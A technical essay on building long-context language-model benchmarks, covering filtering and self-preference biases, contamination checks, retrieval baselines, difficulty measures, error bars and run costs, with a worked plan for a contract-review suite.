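Using a model to help choose the questions removes some that the model would have answered correctly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 older language models and four short-text datasets. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, then removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but none scored above 45% after the questions were filtered using the strongest model.

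The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter were disadvantaged most. Human annotators had disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining questions. Phang and colleagues conclude that designers should watch for these effects, but not that they should stop filtering.

Their filter was much harsher than the one in *LongBench v2*, but even a mild filter can put the filtering models at a disadvantage. Suppose that three filtering models each answer 45% of the drafts correctly, and that the filter removes the 25% that all three get right. Each model's score then falls to 20 out of 75, or 26.7%. Suppose also that a model not used for filtering scored 60% on the drafts and got 80% of the removed questions right. Its score falls only to 53.3%, so its lead over the filtering models grows from 15 points to nearly 27.

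GPT-4o-mini, one of the models used to filter questions for *LongBench v2*, scored 29.3% on the finished benchmark when answering directly, slightly below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 21 points below the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Bai and colleagues cite its result as evidence that small models do poorly on these questions. Some of the gap may come from the filtering instead, but we can't tell how much without GPT-4o-mini's score on the rejected drafts. The designers reduce this bias, but don't remove it, by keeping a question if even one of three models answers it incorrectly and by having reviewers reject unnatural questions.

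### Do drafted questions suit the models that drafted them?

In *LongBench Pro*, the five models that drafted the questions take five of the top six places out of 46. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is closely related to one of them, is fifth. The five would probably have ranked high even on questions they hadn't drafted, because Chen and colleagues picked them for being among the strongest models available. They also filtered the questions, which should lower their scores.

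Chen and colleagues rely on human verification and on using several models. When they explain their difficulty labels, which also depend on model failures, they argue that a varied group of models avoids the bias of a single one. Using several drafters limits any advantage one drafter has over the others more than it limits any advantage the drafters share over the other 41 models. A direct test would be to publish which model drafted each question and compare each drafter's score on its own questions with its score on the rest. The published results don't include this.

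Two studies have measured the bias in tests that models wrote without human checking. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the group's average and compared this ratio with the ratio on a human-written test. The models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60%, these are advantages of about 6 and 3.5 points.

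They then looked for the source by letting a model supply only the wording, only the choice of questions or only the answers:

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key that the model repeats | 67% | 80% |
| Questions in areas where the model is strong | 18% | 11% |
| Familiar wording | 15% | 9% |

The percentages are rough, since the three effects add up to more than the total advantage. The result still supports Chen and colleagues' procedure, because most of the bias comes from wrong answer keys, which human verification removes. Mixing several generators and having them correct each other's answers also helped, raising the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

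In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. When a model wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, the model's test ranked it on average 0.09 to 0.24 places higher than the other two models' tests did. When the model also judged the translations, this advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first. The languages included Bemba and Aymara, in which each model wrote repetitive text that was easier for it to translate. Xu and colleagues expect less bias in languages the models handle well, so these figures probably overstate the bias for English contracts.

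Neither study used long documents, where the most likely remaining bias is in the choice of what to ask. A drafting model can only write questions about passages it has noticed and understood, and human reviewers who see only the drafts won't know what it left out.

### Writing the contract questions

Lawyers should write the questions for the contract suite, since they know what they look for in a review. Models can help afterwards:

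1. A lawyer reads the whole contract and writes several questions, with the clause numbers that support each answer.
2. A second lawyer reads the contract and answers the questions without seeing the key.
3. Several models answer too. The lawyers look up every clause that a model lists and the key omits.
4. A third lawyer settles disagreements. If two readings are defensible, the question needs rewording, even if the answer stays the same.
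5. Someone who took no part checks a random sample against the full contracts, including questions that the models answered "correctly". If 100 items contain no wrong reference, the true rate is probably below 3%.

Two lawyers need about eight hours to read a contract of 70,000 tokens. Using ten questions per contract instead of one reduces the reading time to about 48 minutes per question, but the designer learns less from ten questions on one contract than from ten on different contracts.

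The lawyers also need a rule for questions about things that aren't in the document. In MMLongBench-Doc, 14 "how many" questions about absent things had the answer 0 and 56 others had "Not answerable", though some of the questions were almost identical in form. Zhang accepts "none" only if the place that the question names exists and the thing is demonstrably missing from it. For example, if a question asks about payment dates in Schedule 2 of a contract, the right answer is "none" if Schedule 2 exists but has no payment dates, and that the question can't be answered if there is no Schedule 2.

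The designer should not drop a question merely because the models in the ranking pass or fail it. If the set is too easy, the designer can filter it using models outside the ranking and also publish the scores on the rejected questions.

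## Testing whether a question needs the long document

A question with a correct answer key can still be a poor test of long reading. Suppose an item asks which state's law governs a contract between two New York companies. A model that has never seen the contract would probably guess New York. To find such questions, a designer can run the same model on the same questions several times and change only what it gets to read:

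| What the model receives | If it scores about as well as on the full document | If its score is very different |
|---|---|---|
| No document | It knows the answers or can guess them | Much lower: the answers depend on the document |
| Only the opening | The opening contains or repeats the evidence | Much lower: some of the evidence comes later |
| Passages chosen by a search system | A few passages are enough | Much lower: the search missed something, or the task needs most of the text |
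| Only the evidence | The surrounding text does little harm | Much higher: the model has trouble finding or using the evidence in the full text |

If the model fails even when given only the marked evidence, the document's length isn't the cause. The task may be too hard for the model, the evidence may be incomplete, or the answer key may be wrong.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines three of these scores into the share of the evidence's benefit that survives in the full text:

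$$R = \frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{evidence}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose two models both score 60 with the full documents and 90 with only the evidence, but without any document one scores 10 and the other scores 50. The evidence alone raises the first model's score by 80 points and the full documents raise it by 50, so the model keeps 63% of the benefit when it has to read the full documents. The second model keeps 10 of 40 points, or 25%, and could earn 50 of its 60 points without reading.

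The share R is meaningless if the evidence doesn't raise the score, and unstable if the evidence raises it only a little. If a model scores 70 without the document and 74 with the evidence, a two-point change in its full-document score moves R by 50 percentage points. Xia therefore calculates R only for groups of questions on which the evidence helps, and also reports the plain scores. R can exceed 1 because the full text may contain useful passages that nobody marked as evidence.

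### Asking without the document

On questions about single documents in *MGAL*, models' average accuracy was 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. Without it, models could still give 2030 as the date for a set of malaria targets, which is public knowledge, but one model answered "many" when asked how many obstacles a text described, and the text named two.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions without the document, some of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and the designer has to account for them. GPT-4o answered 33.1% of the questions in *LongBench v2* correctly without the documents. If it could answer a share x of the questions without guessing and chose at random from four options on the rest, then x + (1 − x)/4 = 0.331, so x is about 11%.

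A filter can also remove questions that the model answered correctly by luck. A model has a 25% chance of guessing the answer to a four-option question correctly, so a filter based on one attempt would discard a quarter of the questions that need the document. Asking each question three times with the options shuffled, and removing only those the model gets right every time, would reduce this loss to about 1.6%.

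*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, tested three models on 1,604 questions without the case files. It removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. The prompt told the models to abstain when they weren't confident, so this filter is better at catching answers they remembered than answers they could have guessed. *RECON* notes that the three models' scores without the files on the remaining questions are no longer a fair baseline, because the filter removed questions that these models had answered correctly.

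A score above zero is also weak evidence of contamination, the presence of the test's documents, questions or answers in a model's training data. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) infers contamination because every model it tested had an F1 above zero without the documents. But an answer gets an F1 above zero if it shares any word with the correct answer, and a model can sometimes guess the name of a country or a "yes". A model that gives details it could hardly guess, such as an exact figure from an obscure report, would be better evidence.

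### Reading only the opening

The near-tie in *SCROLLS* between BART (29.01) and the Longformer (29.16), which read up to sixteen times as much text, looks like a warning that the suite doesn't need long reading. The scores on the seven datasets show that the tie came from large differences in both directions. For the three summary datasets, the table gives the combined ROUGE measure, calculated from the published scores:

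| Dataset | BART, 1,024 tokens | Longformer, 16,384 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 27.2 | 35.0 | +7.8 |
| TV episodes | 13.1 | 11.9 | −1.2 |
| Meetings | 17.6 | 14.7 | −2.9 |
| Scientific papers | 26.3 | 26.6 | +0.3 |
| Books and film scripts | 15.4 | 18.5 | +3.1 |
| Stories and articles (QuALITY) | 26.0 | 25.8 | −0.2 |
| Non-disclosure agreements | 77.4 | 71.5 | −5.9 |

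The team suspected undertraining, which would explain this pattern. The Longformer started from BART's parameters and had no further pretraining on long texts, so it had to adapt to a different attention mechanism while learning each task. Its two clear gains were on the two datasets with the most examples, where it had the most chance to adapt.

A fairer test compares the same model at different input limits. The Longformer gained 2.1 points when its limit rose from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and BART gained 2.7 when its limit rose from 256 to 1,024, so more text helped, but not by much.

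The check also needs a model that can do the task. Always choosing the most common option on QuALITY scored 25.2, so neither BART nor the Longformer had really learned to answer those questions, and we can't tell from their equal scores whether the questions need the whole story. On government reports, copying the opening scored 25.6, close to BART's 27.2. Reports often begin with their main points, so a designer who wants to test long reading should ask about something the introduction leaves out.

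### How far apart the answer's words are

The team behind *SCROLLS* also measured how widely each answer's material is spread through the text, which doesn't require running a model:

1. List every pair of neighbouring words in the reference answer.
2. Find the first place where each pair occurs in the document, and ignore pairs that don't occur.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of those positions.

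Suppose the reference answer is "Acme supplies steel until 1 March". In the contract, "Acme supplies" and "supplies steel" first occur at words 100 and 101, and "until 1" and "1 March" at words 4,100 and 4,101. "Steel until" doesn't occur. The mean position of the four pairs found is 2,100.5, and each pair is about 2,000 words from that mean, so the spread is about 2,000 words. If the date were in the next sentence, with its two pairs at words 110 and 111, the spread would be about 5 words.

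In SQuAD and Natural Questions, two widely used sets of questions on Wikipedia articles, the spread is typically under five words. In the question-answering and contract datasets of *SCROLLS*, it is usually hundreds of words. The spread for the summaries in *SCROLLS* averages 1.5 to 2 times that for summaries of academic papers.

The measure is useful for comparing datasets but unreliable for single items. The answer "Laura Lyons" contains only one pair of words, so its spread is zero, although the question about the burnt letter needs several passages. Common pairs can make the spread too large. If an answer contains "of the", the measure records the first "of the" in the document, which is probably on page 1 and unrelated to the evidence. Paraphrased answers may share too few pairs with the document to measure.

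### What search can replace

An and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, which read up to 16,000 tokens of each text, with the 4,000-token version of GPT-3.5, which received the four most relevant pieces of about 1,000 tokens each. They tested both on six closed-ended tasks:

| Task | Average length in tokens | Full text | Retrieved pieces | Lead of full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL lectures | 3,907 | 78.43 | 76.95 | 1.48 |
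| Maths with 16 examples | 5,557 | 84.00 | 23.00 | 61.00 |
| QuALITY stories | 7,169 | 61.38 | 58.91 | 2.47 |
| Coursera lectures | 9,075 | 63.51 | 61.77 | 1.74 |
| Science fiction | 16,381 | 64.84 | 71.09 | −6.25 |
| Program output | 31,575 | 12.22 | 6.66 | 5.56 |
| Average of six | | 60.73 | 49.73 | 11.00 |
| Average without maths | | 56.08 | 55.08 | 1.00 |

The maths task accounts for more than 10 of the 11 points, and the two methods scored nearly the same on the other five tasks. An and colleagues still conclude that retrieval does worse because some tasks are hard to solve by simple search.

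Even the maths result probably doesn't show a need for long input. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 79% with only eight of the examples. Four pieces of 1,000 tokens would also contain about 70% of the average maths input, so losing the other 30% is unlikely to explain a drop of 61 points. More likely, the search system cut worked solutions in half or separated the new problem from its instruction.

The other rows have problems too. Four pieces hold nearly all of an average TOEFL lecture, so that comparison hardly tests retrieval. The programs are about twice as long as the larger model's context window, so the "full text" model didn't receive the full text. Its lead there is also only five of 90 programs.

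An average lead like this depends on the mix of tasks. If the suite had six more tasks with a one-point lead each, the overall lead would fall from 11 points to 6, even though neither system had changed. A designer who claims that a suite requires reading long documents should publish the lead for each task.

On open-ended tasks, GPT-3.5's win rate against the full-text model (50% would be a tie) was about 40% when it read only the first 4,000 tokens and 47% when it read retrieved pieces. The opening was clearly not enough for these tasks, but retrieval made up most of the difference.

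A low score with retrieved passages can mean either that the search missed the evidence or that the model failed to use it, so the designer should record how often the search found the marked evidence. Xia tested five open-weight models on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the models did better with full texts than with retrieved passages. Better search narrowed some of the gaps, but full texts still gave better results.

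### When the model has the evidence

A model that does well with only the evidence but worse on the full document has not necessarily failed to find the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on problems in maths, question answering and coding, with irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. The models scored substantially lower on the longer inputs, even in cases where they could reproduce the evidence word for word.

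*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reports a different result for newer models. On generated questions that need two connected facts, all the leading models it tested stayed near 100% accuracy as the text grew from 10,000 to 1,000,000 characters. The models had improved in the year between the two studies, but the task may also have been too easy to show a loss. To test whether length still interferes with reasoning, a designer needs questions that models sometimes get wrong even when given only the evidence.

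### Defences against remembered answers

Removing every question that a model can answer from memory would leave few questions about famous books, so some designers change the material instead. An and colleagues chose science fiction whose facts contradict real physics. They argue that many long documents are private, so a model should trust the text over what it learned in training. This approach works only with certain texts, and their set has just 64 questions on seven stories.

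*∞Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) renames the main characters and other prominent entities in novels, and in the questions and answers about them. This stops a model from matching a name to a remembered fact, but the plot stays the same. If Sir Charles became Sir Edmund in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, a model could still recognise the story from the giant hound on the moor, recall who wrote the letter and look for that character's new name. Memory could help even more with summaries, because the reference summaries come from the web.

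Yuan and colleagues go further and replace facts. Annotators choose words or phrases in the question, answer and documents, write substitutes, apply them throughout the text, and revise any that cause contradictions. One set of multi-step Wikipedia questions shows the effect. The last two columns give the scores with the altered documents, at 16k and 256k words:

| Model | No document, original facts | No document, replaced facts | Document, 16k | Document, 256k |
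|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3.52 | 2.43 | 3.99 | 0.75 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 12.24 | 4.96 | 16.98 | 6.68 |
| Yi-6B-200k | 16.11 | 6.06 | 23.55 | 2.01 |

Replacing the original facts more than halved the scores that ChatGLM3 and Yi could get from memory. It also showed that Yi scored lower with 256k words to read than with no document, a failure the original facts would have hidden.

The drawback of replacing true facts in the document with false ones is that a model may reject the false fact and answer with the true one it learned in training. Yuan and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, since the prompt restricts answers to the text. That is defensible, but the score then partly measures whether a model will repeat a false claim when it has learned the true one. Replacing details that nobody would know, such as the date of a private meeting, avoids the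 conflict.

Yuan and colleagues also insert confusing facts to detect models that answer by loosely matching words. GPT-4 drafts statements similar to the evidence, and annotators correct any that contradict it. When GPT-4 wrote that Albert Einstein was an Italian astronomer, an annotator changed the name to Albert Beverley. At 16k words on one dataset, adding these facts lowered ChatGLM3's score from 41.46 to 31.97, while five other models lost between 0.47 and 4.89 points. Confusing facts complement replacement but can't substitute for it, because a model that has memorized the right answer could still give it.

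New material gives the strongest protection, at least at first, against questions that models can answer without the document. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reports that GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of CL-bench tasks without the context, although the all-or-nothing scoring would hide partial knowledge.

Fresh documents offer similar protection with less writing. *AcademicEval*, for example, has models write sections of recent academic papers, and its designers can add newer papers as models' training data comes to include the older ones. A paper written after a model was trained can't be in its training data, although much of the background will be. But scores from different years come from different papers, so a designer has to run old and new models on the same set to compare them.

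Keeping test answers private also helps. *SCROLLS* publishes only the inputs of its test items, and researchers submit their models' outputs to a website for scoring. This makes it harder to train on the answers, but the suite reuses existing datasets, so some answers may be available elsewhere. Private answers also don't help when the novel itself was in the model's training data.

### Separating skill from loss with length

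None of these defences makes two models equally good at the task itself. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, measure that skill on short inputs and then calculate how much of it a model loses on long ones. They run eight tasks, with 100 items per task at each length, and pad the relevant documents with others of a similar kind. Base ability B is the average score at 2k, 4k and 6k tokens. The relative change at length l, which they call LongScore, is

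$$LC_l = \frac{S_l - B}{B}$$

where S is the score at that length. They report these results, averaging the long inputs over five lengths from 8k to 128k:

| Model | Base ability | Average on long inputs | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

Ordinary scores rank the models in the same order on long inputs as on short ones, so the ranking mostly reflects general skill. By relative loss, Llama-3.1-8B comes first and Qwen2.5-14B last. This helps a developer compare methods of extending a context window. However, a model that scored 10 at every length would have a perfect LongScore of zero. A lawyer should still prefer Qwen2.5-14B on these figures, because it gets more answers right.

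Yang and colleagues also argue that LongScore separates models more clearly. Gemini-1.5-Pro led Gemini-1.5-Flash by 1.8 points on ordinary *HELMET* scores and by 3.1 on LongScore. But dividing by a base of about 0.6 enlarges any difference, including one due to chance, so the bigger gap isn't better evidence that the models differ. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that LongScore becomes unstable when a model's base ability is low.

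Guessing also distorts the relative loss. If a model's score falls from 45% to 35% on four-option questions, it has lost 22% of its score but half of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Subtracting the score without the document from both numbers, as in Xia's formula, corrects for this. Yang and colleagues instead drop questions that a model answers well without any context. A designer who does this should drop the same questions for every model, or the models' scores will be based on different questions.

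### What makes a long question hard

Two questions on documents of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, studied 6,550 questions from 17 tasks, with contexts of 32k to 256k tokens, and measured three properties of each question:

$$\text{Scope} = \frac{E}{L} \qquad \text{Dispersion} = \frac{H - E}{L - E}$$

L is the length of the document, E is the total length of the evidence, and H is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent steps. A question about which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because the model must look up both release dates before it can compare them.

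Suppose the evidence about the burnt letter consists of four 100-word passages, all within a 3,000-word stretch of a 59,000-word book. The scope is 400/59,000, or 0.7%, and the dispersion is 2,600/58,600, or 4.4%. Both measures are calculated from the evidence itself, so they avoid the false zero that the word-pair method gives for "Laura Lyons".

Qin and colleagues applied two of the checks above before measuring anything. They discarded questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the document. Where a source had no marked evidence, a model collected passages, and the question stayed only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from those passages three times out of three. They then tested four models and estimated the change in score, in percentage points, when each property rises from a low value to a high one for its task (the 25th and 75th percentiles). The last two columns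 show the effect of a similar rise in length on questions where the property is low or high:

| Property | Change in score | Effect of length when low | Effect of length when high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | – | – |
| Scope | −2.14 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −1.16 | −1.82 |

Scope and depth therefore matter about as much as length, and length lowers scores more when the evidence is plentiful or scattered. For depth, the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance. The effects also add up, as the 164 questions moderately high on scope, depth and length scored 5.4 points below the average for their task and model.

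The effects are one or two points, so Qin and colleagues overstate them by calling the correlations strong and the decline with dispersed evidence sharp. Adding the three properties to a prediction based on task, model and length reduced its error by only 0.58%, far less than knowing the task did. The pattern also varied between models, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring slightly higher on questions with more evidence. Some real effects may be larger than the estimates, because two models agreed on a question's depth only 65.6% of the time and the evidence check probably removed many of the hardest questions.

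These are associations, so they don't prove that scattered evidence causes errors. Questions with scattered evidence may also have less familiar subjects or vaguer wording. Qin and colleagues suggest testing for causes by changing the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning the same.

### Checks for the contract suite

Suppose a model outside the final ranking gets these scores in a pilot:

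| Task | No contract | First 2,000 tokens | Retrieved clauses | Evidence only | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the liability clause | 2 | 6 | 88 | 95 | 90 |
| Label a statement | 45 | 52 | 70 | 90 | 72 |
| Count the payments due | 5 | 8 | 30 | 85 | 40 |

The liability task needs the contract, but searching it works almost as well as reading it in full. The task belongs in the suite because lawyers do it, though a high score is weak evidence that a model can use a whole document. The payment task tests that much better. The model can count when it is given the right clauses, but with the full contract it gets only 35/80, or 44%, of the benefit it gets from those clauses.

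With three equally common labels, guessing should score 33%, so a score of 45% without the contract suggests that the wording of the statements hints at the correct label. Perhaps most of the false statements contain "never" or "in all cases". A lawyer can rewrite the statements and run the check again.

Some public contracts will be in models' training data, so the designer should also edit a few contracts to change the correct answers. For example, a lawyer could raise a liability cap from $5 million to $7 million everywhere it appears and check that nothing else in the contract depends on the old figure. A model that still answers $5 million is relying on memory or on the usual cap in such contracts.

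Benchmark designers can also use contracts to test dispersion directly. Many contracts put their definitions in a separate section, which a lawyer can often move without changing the meaning. If the same question is harder when the definition is 60,000 tokens from the clause that uses it than when both are on the same page, distance is the likely cause, because both versions have the same wording.

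## Deciding how many documents and questions to use

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly when a contract's definition is next to the clause that uses it, and 62% when the definition is 60,000 tokens away. The distance may be the cause, or the designer may have drawn an unlucky set of contracts. Using more items reduces the role of luck, but long items use up a budget quickly. With 100 million input tokens per model, counting 1K as 1,000 tokens, a designer could afford:

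| Input length | Items | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 12,500 | ±0.9 points |
| 32K | 3,125 | ±1.8 points |
| 128K | about 780 | ±3.5 points |
| 1M | 100 | ±9.8 points |

The margins follow Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the designer could have used. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, then

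$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Over many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the larger set. The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for wrong answer keys or documents that differ from the ones people use.

With a fixed token budget, the margin of error grows with the square root of the input length, so making items 16 times as long makes the margin four times as wide. A margin of ±0.9 points with 1M-token inputs would take 12,500 items, or 12.5 billion tokens.

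For scores with partial credit, such as F1, the designer should replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the item scores, which is usually smaller. Miller points out that the developers of Llama 3 made some of their confidence intervals too wide by applying the formula for right-or-wrong scores to F1.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard error bars are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets 98 of 100 items right, the standard 95% confidence interval is 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible scores. The Wilson interval, an alternative for small samples, is 93.0% to 99.4%.

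### Several questions on one document

Asking ten questions about each document is a cheap way to get more items, but the answers are not independent. If a novel is confusing, or a model's window cuts off its ending, the model will probably get several questions about it wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between scores on two questions about the same document, and m the number of questions per document. The design effect, a standard quantity in survey statistics, is

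$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. With 1,000 questions on 100 documents and a ρ of 0.3, D is 3.7 and n_eff is 270. If ρ is 1, each document counts as a single item.

Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for grouping, using results from Anthropic's models on three short-text tests. The last two columns below can be calculated from those figures:

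| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,890 | 0.09 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 | 0.28 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of its effective sample size. The values of ρ are rough, because they are calculated as if every group in a test had the same number of questions. But ρ still varies too much between tests for a designer to use one test's value for another.

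In *L-Eval*, the science-fiction task has 64 questions on seven documents, or about nine each. Assuming equal numbers of questions per document and a score of 50%, the task has this precision:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 64 | ±12.3 points |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 35 | ±16.5 points |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 19 | ±22.7 points |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 13 | ±27.6 points |

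Even these margins are too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.96 assumes many documents. For seven documents it should be about 2.45, which widens ±22.7 to ±28.4. On this task, GPT-3.5 scored 6.25 points higher with retrieved passages than with the full text. That difference is four questions out of 64, far too few to show that retrieval is better.

### When another question is worth asking

If every question costs a full reading of the document, new documents are always the better purchase. But some providers charge less for input they have recently processed, which makes further questions on the same document cheaper. Suppose each further question costs a share q of the first. For a fixed budget, the best number of questions per document is about

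$$m^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)(1-q)}{\rho q}}$$

The table spends the price of 100 million ordinary tokens on 128K documents. It assumes that ρ is 0.3 and that repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, and ignores the short questions and answers:

| Questions per document | Documents | Questions | Margin with discount | Margin without discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 781 | 781 | ±3.5 | ±3.5 |
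| 2 | 710 | 1,420 | ±3.0 | ±4.0 |
| 5 | 558 | 2,790 | ±2.8 | ±5.2 |
| 10 | 411 | 4,112 | ±2.9 | ±6.7 |
| 20 | 269 | 5,388 | ±3.5 | ±9.1 |

With the discount, about five questions per document is best, but 20 are no better than one. Without the discount, even two are worse than one. At this ρ, a second question is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 54% as much as the first.

The result depends on ρ, which the designer can estimate from a pilot or from earlier results. The pilot should include many documents, because a handful gives a very poor estimate of ρ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) covers this way of planning a test's precision.

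### What a run costs

Prices differ between models and change often, so it is easiest to plan in tokens and convert to dollars at the end. At $1 per million input tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens comes to $100. A full run of *ATLAS* uses about 1,711 million tokens per model, which would cost about $1,711 at the same rate.

Output can add a lot to the cost, especially for models that reason at length. In the LongHarness Bench results of September 2026, GPT-5.6-sol cost an average of $0.82 per item when it read the inputs directly. Most of these inputs were around 100K to 120K tokens. At that rate, 780 items would cost about $640, and testing 26 equally expensive models would cost about $16,600.

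Long-context benchmarks can take many hours to run on researchers' own hardware. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) report in *MiniLongBench* that some models needed 15 to 30 hours to complete *LongBench* on eight RTX 3090 graphics cards. Long inputs also fill the cards' memory, which makes it hard to run several items at once.

The cost of a model judge depends mainly on the number of answers, as long as the judge doesn't read the documents. Suppose that grading one answer takes three calls of 1,500 tokens each:

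| Test | Tokens to answer | Tokens to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 items at 8K | 100 million | 56 million |
| 780 items at 128K | 100 million | 3.5 million |
| 100 items at 1M | 100 million | 0.45 million |

Judging is therefore a large expense for a big set of short items but a small one for long documents. An and colleagues estimated in 2023 that judging with GPT-4 cost roughly five cents per answer. Even at that rate, judging 780 answers would cost about $41, compared with $640 for producing them.

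### Comparing two models on the same items

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. If both models answer the same questions, the designer can compare them question by question, which removes much of the luck. Suppose model A gets 70% of 500 independent questions right and model B gets 65%:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 300 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 125 |

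Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests gives a difference of 5 points with a margin of ±5.8, which could easily be chance. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which is zero for the 425 questions where the models agree. The margin falls to ±3.4, so A is probably better. In general, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(A,B)}$$

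The correlation is positive when the models tend to do badly on the same questions, and is about 0.66 in this example. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra items. Calculating it requires each model's score on every question, so designers should publish these scores as well as the averages. When several questions share a document, the differences need the same correction for grouping as ordinary scores.

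Pairing also works when one model is tested under two conditions. In the contract example at the start, the designer can compare the model's answer on each contract when the definition is nearby with its answer when the definition is far away.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared all pairs of models on many short-text tests. For each test, the standard error of the paired difference between two models was close to the standard error of a single model's score. Readers can therefore estimate the margin of error for comparing two similar models from the published accuracy and the number of items. This estimate is less reliable when models score near the guessing rate on multiple-choice questions, because pairing helps less there.

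A designer can combine this rule with Miller's sample-size formula to find the smallest true difference that a test would detect four times out of five:

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the budget of 100 million tokens would be enough to detect a difference of 1.3 points at 8K, 5.0 at 128K and 14.0 at 1M. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference if a model's score on each question never varies between attempts. With one ordinary answer per question, Wang's rule implies that detecting the same difference takes about 2,180 independent items, or 279 million tokens at 128K.

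### Asking the same question again

Some of the noise arises because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Wang found that this source of noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons of two models. On a set of 500 maths problems, it was about twice as large. If the ratio held on a long-context test, collecting four answers per question instead of one would reduce the margin by about 37%. A designer should check the ratio in a pilot, since neither Miller nor Wang measured it on long documents.

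Collecting several answers to each question requires no new questions and can use the discount for repeated input. But no number of repeated answers can show how a model would do on documents outside the test. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, isn't a good substitute for repeated answers. Wang found about the same total noise at low and high temperatures on a set of programming questions, because at the low temperature the answers varied less but the choice of questions added more noise.

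### What the suites' sizes can support

The table applies these formulas to the main suites. It assumes independent right-or-wrong items and 50% accuracy, so shared documents would make the real figures worse and partial credit would often make them better:

| Suite | Group of items | Items | 95% margin | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZeroSCROLLS* | One task | 260 to 500 | ±4.4 to 6.1 | 6.3 to 8.7 |
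| *LongBench* | One dataset, usually | 200 | ±6.9 | 9.9 |
| *L-Eval* | One task | 11 to 269 | ±6.0 to 29.5 | 8.5 to 42 |
| *LongBench v2* | Whole suite | 503 | ±4.4 | 6.2 |
| *LongBench Pro* | Whole suite | 1,500 | ±2.5 | 3.6 |
| *LongBench Pro* | One length | 250 | ±6.2 | 8.9 |
| *LongBench Pro* | One task | 60 | ±12.7 | 18 |
| *ATLAS* | One component at one length | about 100 | ±9.8 | 14 |

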